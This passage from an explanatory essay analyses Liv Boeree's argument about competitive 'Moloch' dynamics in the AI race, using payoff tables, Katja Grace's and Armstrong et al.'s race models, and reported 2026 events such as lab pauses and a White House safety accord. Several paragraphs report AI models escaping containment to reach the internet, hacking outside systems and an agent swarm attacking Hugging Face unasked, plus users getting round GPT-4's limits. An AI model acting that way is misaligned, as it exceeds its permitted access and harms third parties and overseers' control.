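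Her example of car safety shows where a race to the top could work. People pay for a better airbag because it protects them and their families, and businesses will likewise pay for an AI system that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. But a customer who pays extra to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe gets only a tiny part of the benefit, while everyone else gets the rest for free, which is the same reason the fish farmer doesn't buy a filter. Companies will compete on this kind of safety only if somebody other than the ordinary customer rewards it, such as a government, an insurer or the engineers they hope to hire.

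### What does it cost a leader to stop?

Boeree posted the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, and asked for feedback. A commenter who works on game theory and AI alignment approved of almost all of it but doubted the advice to company leaders. Boeree seemed to suggest that the key question was whether leaders were willing to stop playing Moloch's game. The commenter thought willingness might achieve nothing, because leaders who tried "would just get fired", and that it mattered more how free they were to refuse and what they would lose by refusing. The commenter therefore saw the task as making it possible for companies to compete on safety, rather than telling them they should.

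Appeals to conscience also affect who ends up in charge, because boards may replace the executives who act on them. Suppose that each time a chief executive delays a product for safety reasons, there is an even chance that the board replaces them. After three delays, seven out of eight cautious executives would have lost their jobs, and their successors would know that the delays were the reason.

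Boeree's own experience shows how much depends on what people stand to lose by refusing. She told Greenberg that she had gained followers by speaking out against beauty filters. Refusing did her little harm, though she might not have gained followers if thousands of others had been taking the same stand. On the same podcast she called bottom-up change one of the most promising approaches to Moloch, citing the decline of slavery and growing concern for animals. Greenberg noted that slaveholders in the United States had been forced to stop. When people would lose their livelihood by refusing, laws have often been needed as well as conscience.

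The thread contains no reply from Boeree, but she came close to the researcher's view when she spoke to Topol in January 2024. She said that both the mindset of the people building AI and the game they are in needed attention, and that even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would still be trapped. That is hard to reconcile with relying mainly on wise leaders, though it fits the slogan near the end of her talk, to change the game instead of hating the players.

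She also told Topol that she would welcome more competition if it were trivially easy to make powerful AI do what people want, because the benefits would come sooner. But she saw no sign that it was easy. She said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, and users were finding ways round its limits within three days of its release. This shows that the testing missed ordinary misuse, but it doesn't show that nobody could control a more powerful system. Still, she thought the companies bore the burden of proof, because people who had never agreed to the gamble would share the losses.

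On Ground Truths, Boeree extended her earlier dilemma about power to information. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen could help a terrorist, but a central authority that decides what everyone may read could become a tyranny. She wanted to avoid both but said she didn't know how.

### The podcast and *The Last Invention*

By then Win-Win had also become a podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, which Boeree launched in 2023. She asks philosophers, scientists, chief executives and athletes how competition works in their fields and how to turn win-lose situations into ones where everybody gains. The conversations range well beyond the AI race. She and Jim Rutt, an advocate of a more cooperative social order called Game B, discussed the difference between consciousness and intelligence and the dangers of ascribing consciousness to AI.

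In November 2025 she appeared with the philosopher William MacAskill in *The Scouts*, an episode of the podcast series *The Last Invention*. The episode describes a 2015 gathering of people who hoped to develop AI cooperatively and safely. Competition between companies and countries has since overwhelmed much of that commitment, including the principle of avoiding a race. Many of them already had the awareness that Boeree asked of leaders in her TED talk, but they had no equivalent of Törbel's official, who could count the cows and collect the fines.

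## Does the AI race behave as Boeree described?

Boeree's argument about AI companies depends on three premises:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Whoever builds AGI first gets most of the prize.
3. No developer can slow down alone without losing.

Competition pushes AI companies to cut back on safety work only if that work takes time, the winner does much better than the runner-up, and the race is close. A company with a two-year lead, for example, could spend one of those years on safety tests and still finish first. Even when all three conditions hold, the outcome depends on how much each company fears the consequences of rushing.

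### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does best when it is hasty and its rival is careful.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. A gains a point by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to be hasty, which gives each 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both were careful.

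In an assurance game, cooperating is each player's best choice if the other can be trusted to cooperate too. Here a company that wins by rushing may be ruined by its own AI, so its payoff is only 3, while two careful companies get 4 each.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is hasty | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B, so there is one equilibrium where both companies are careful and another where both are hasty. (In a third, each company tosses a coin, but any small change in expectations upsets it.) If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average and being hasty is worth 2 + *p*, so A should be careful if *p* is more than a half. Being careful is harder to justify with more rivals. If one hasty company among four rivals is enough to spoil the result, A needs to be about 84% confident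 that each rival will be careful, assuming they decide independently.

In the assurance game, A would be careful if an inspector could prove that B was. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still be hasty despite that proof, because haste would earn 4 points and care only 3. Somebody would also have to penalize haste by more than one point.

### Is AI an arms race?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people assume too readily that AI is an arms race. She started with a simple arms race in which weapons cost 1 unit and a side that builds them alone takes everything the other side has, worth 10 units. Each side should build, whether or not the other does. She then changed the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 units. Now building is a mistake even if the rival builds, because it costs another unit and saves nothing.

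Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as before. One side's average payoffs are:

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

This is an assurance game. Grace pointed out that it would turn back into the arms race if the odds of disaster were very low, and that building would be pointless if they were very high. With her payoffs, those thresholds are 45% and 90%. Few people who run AI companies would put the risk as high as 45%, and Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI destroys humanity. At those odds the game is an arms race, which seems to favour Boeree. But Grace made up the payoffs, and she noted that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times what the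 research costs. If the loss from disaster were 100 units instead of 10, the assurance game would begin at a risk of about 8%.

Leaders who disagree about the risk therefore face different incentives. One who puts the risk at 1% will build regardless, and more worried rivals may then do better to build too. One such optimist is enough to create Boeree's trap, provided the others believe the optimist could win.

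Even if a rival is racing, though, racing may not be a developer's best choice. Grace made a spreadsheet model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, and AGI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. Working only on safety means giving up a 50% chance of finishing first, but it is still the developer's best choice. Half the benefit of its work passes to the rival, and a safer AGI from the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own. The result depends on the rival using the research and on the developer caring more about what happens to the world than about who wins.

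Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. Regulators in the United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetic engineering of humans is closer to Boeree's case, because it could make a country more competitive. Yet countries have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But enhanced children would take decades to give a country any advantage, whereas an AI model can bring in money within weeks.

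Talk of a race can itself make people hasty. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) thought that people keep seeing a race even when the incentives don't support it, because dividing the world into "us" and "them" comes naturally to them. She gave the example of Americans who say that their country can't regulate AI because China would press ahead. If they are right, she wrote, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree. She added that one side can at least win a conventional arms race, but the AI may win this one.

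### How dangerous is the race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety teams keep when they race to build AI. In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

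A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if this value exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

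Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* at 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
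| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. Less obviously, so does knowing where teams stand in the race, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

There are exceptions. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

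When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. Boeree's claim that nobody can slow down alone is therefore too strong for a company that is well ahead or could tolerate a rival's success.

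The model assumes that safety slows teams down and that only the winner matters, so its results can't confirm either premise. They do show that these premises don't make disaster inevitable, because every team chooses total safety if enmity is zero. The results also suggest that inspectors could check on rivals without making the race worse, by confirming that a company follows its safety rules without revealing how close it is to AGI.

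### What the pauses of 2026 showed

Boeree gave no dated forecast, so the events of 2026 can test the mechanism she described but not a prediction.

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose scaling policy Boeree had welcomed, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

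The argument about authoritarian states is close to Boeree's point that a pause would stop only the good companies. A company that drops a promise to stop unilaterally is behaving as her account suggests it would. But competition may not have been the only cause, since Enterprise AI World reported that the change came amid threats from the US Department of Defense.

OpenAI then did stop some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

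OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals and remained one of the leading companies. On 29 September, during the second pause, it launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, and that week it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company can evidently stop part of its work for a fortnight and remain a leader, but nobody has shown that this holds for a year-long pause, which is closer to what Boeree's argument is about.

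The September pause also complicates the claim that safety slows companies down. OpenAI lost training time when it paused, but it paused because its containment had failed, so better precautions might have saved time. A company may still skip precautions if doing so saves time immediately and a failure is only possible. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits Boeree's account, although it doesn't establish that the executives did so out of fear of rivals.

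### The call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should improve more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

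If AI can help build its successor, a small lead could grow quickly, making it more plausible that the first company would get most of the prize. The money alone is already a strong temptation. According to Quartz, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in an earlier essay.

His proposal had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
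- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't require one. It left limits on speed to agreements with others, and Amodei wanted companies to gain time for safety without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. One would expect this from someone who believes that slowing down alone means losing.

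Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Their agreement shows that the leaders could describe a better outcome together. It doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because two careful companies do better than two hasty ones in both payoff tables. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse a slowdown and then break it. If a company slowed down without being forced to, after inspectors had confirmed that its rivals were slowing down, that would be good evidence of an assurance game.

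Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, suspected another motive. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) reports his argument that warnings about AI could benefit established companies and their plans to go public. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and OpenAI had postponed its listing. A slowdown could protect companies already ahead, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

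This is a good reason not to treat the statements as proof of sacrifice, though it doesn't make the warnings false. If a joint slowdown benefits the leaders, they also have a selfish reason to keep to it, but smaller companies trying to catch up would have a reason to stay out.

Companies showed some sign of matching each other on safety. Within days of Amodei's essay, both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to let outside reviewers inspect their work, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). In November Amodei described one way this can happen. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he said those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.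 If so, a company can give up some ground and stay near the front, but this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump at first dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. On 29 September, however, he signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should adopt:

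- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't hack other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to a passage quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

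The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's four layers do not limit how fast a company may develop AI. They could reassure a company's own board, but the auditors report to that board, not to rival companies, and the accord sets no penalty for falling short. It therefore does little to build the trust between companies that an assurance game requires, and even less to change a prisoner's dilemma. Basu reported that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

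In November, Amodei asked for a law that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. A company that wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken would have good reason to support such a law, because it would also bind its American rivals. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law.
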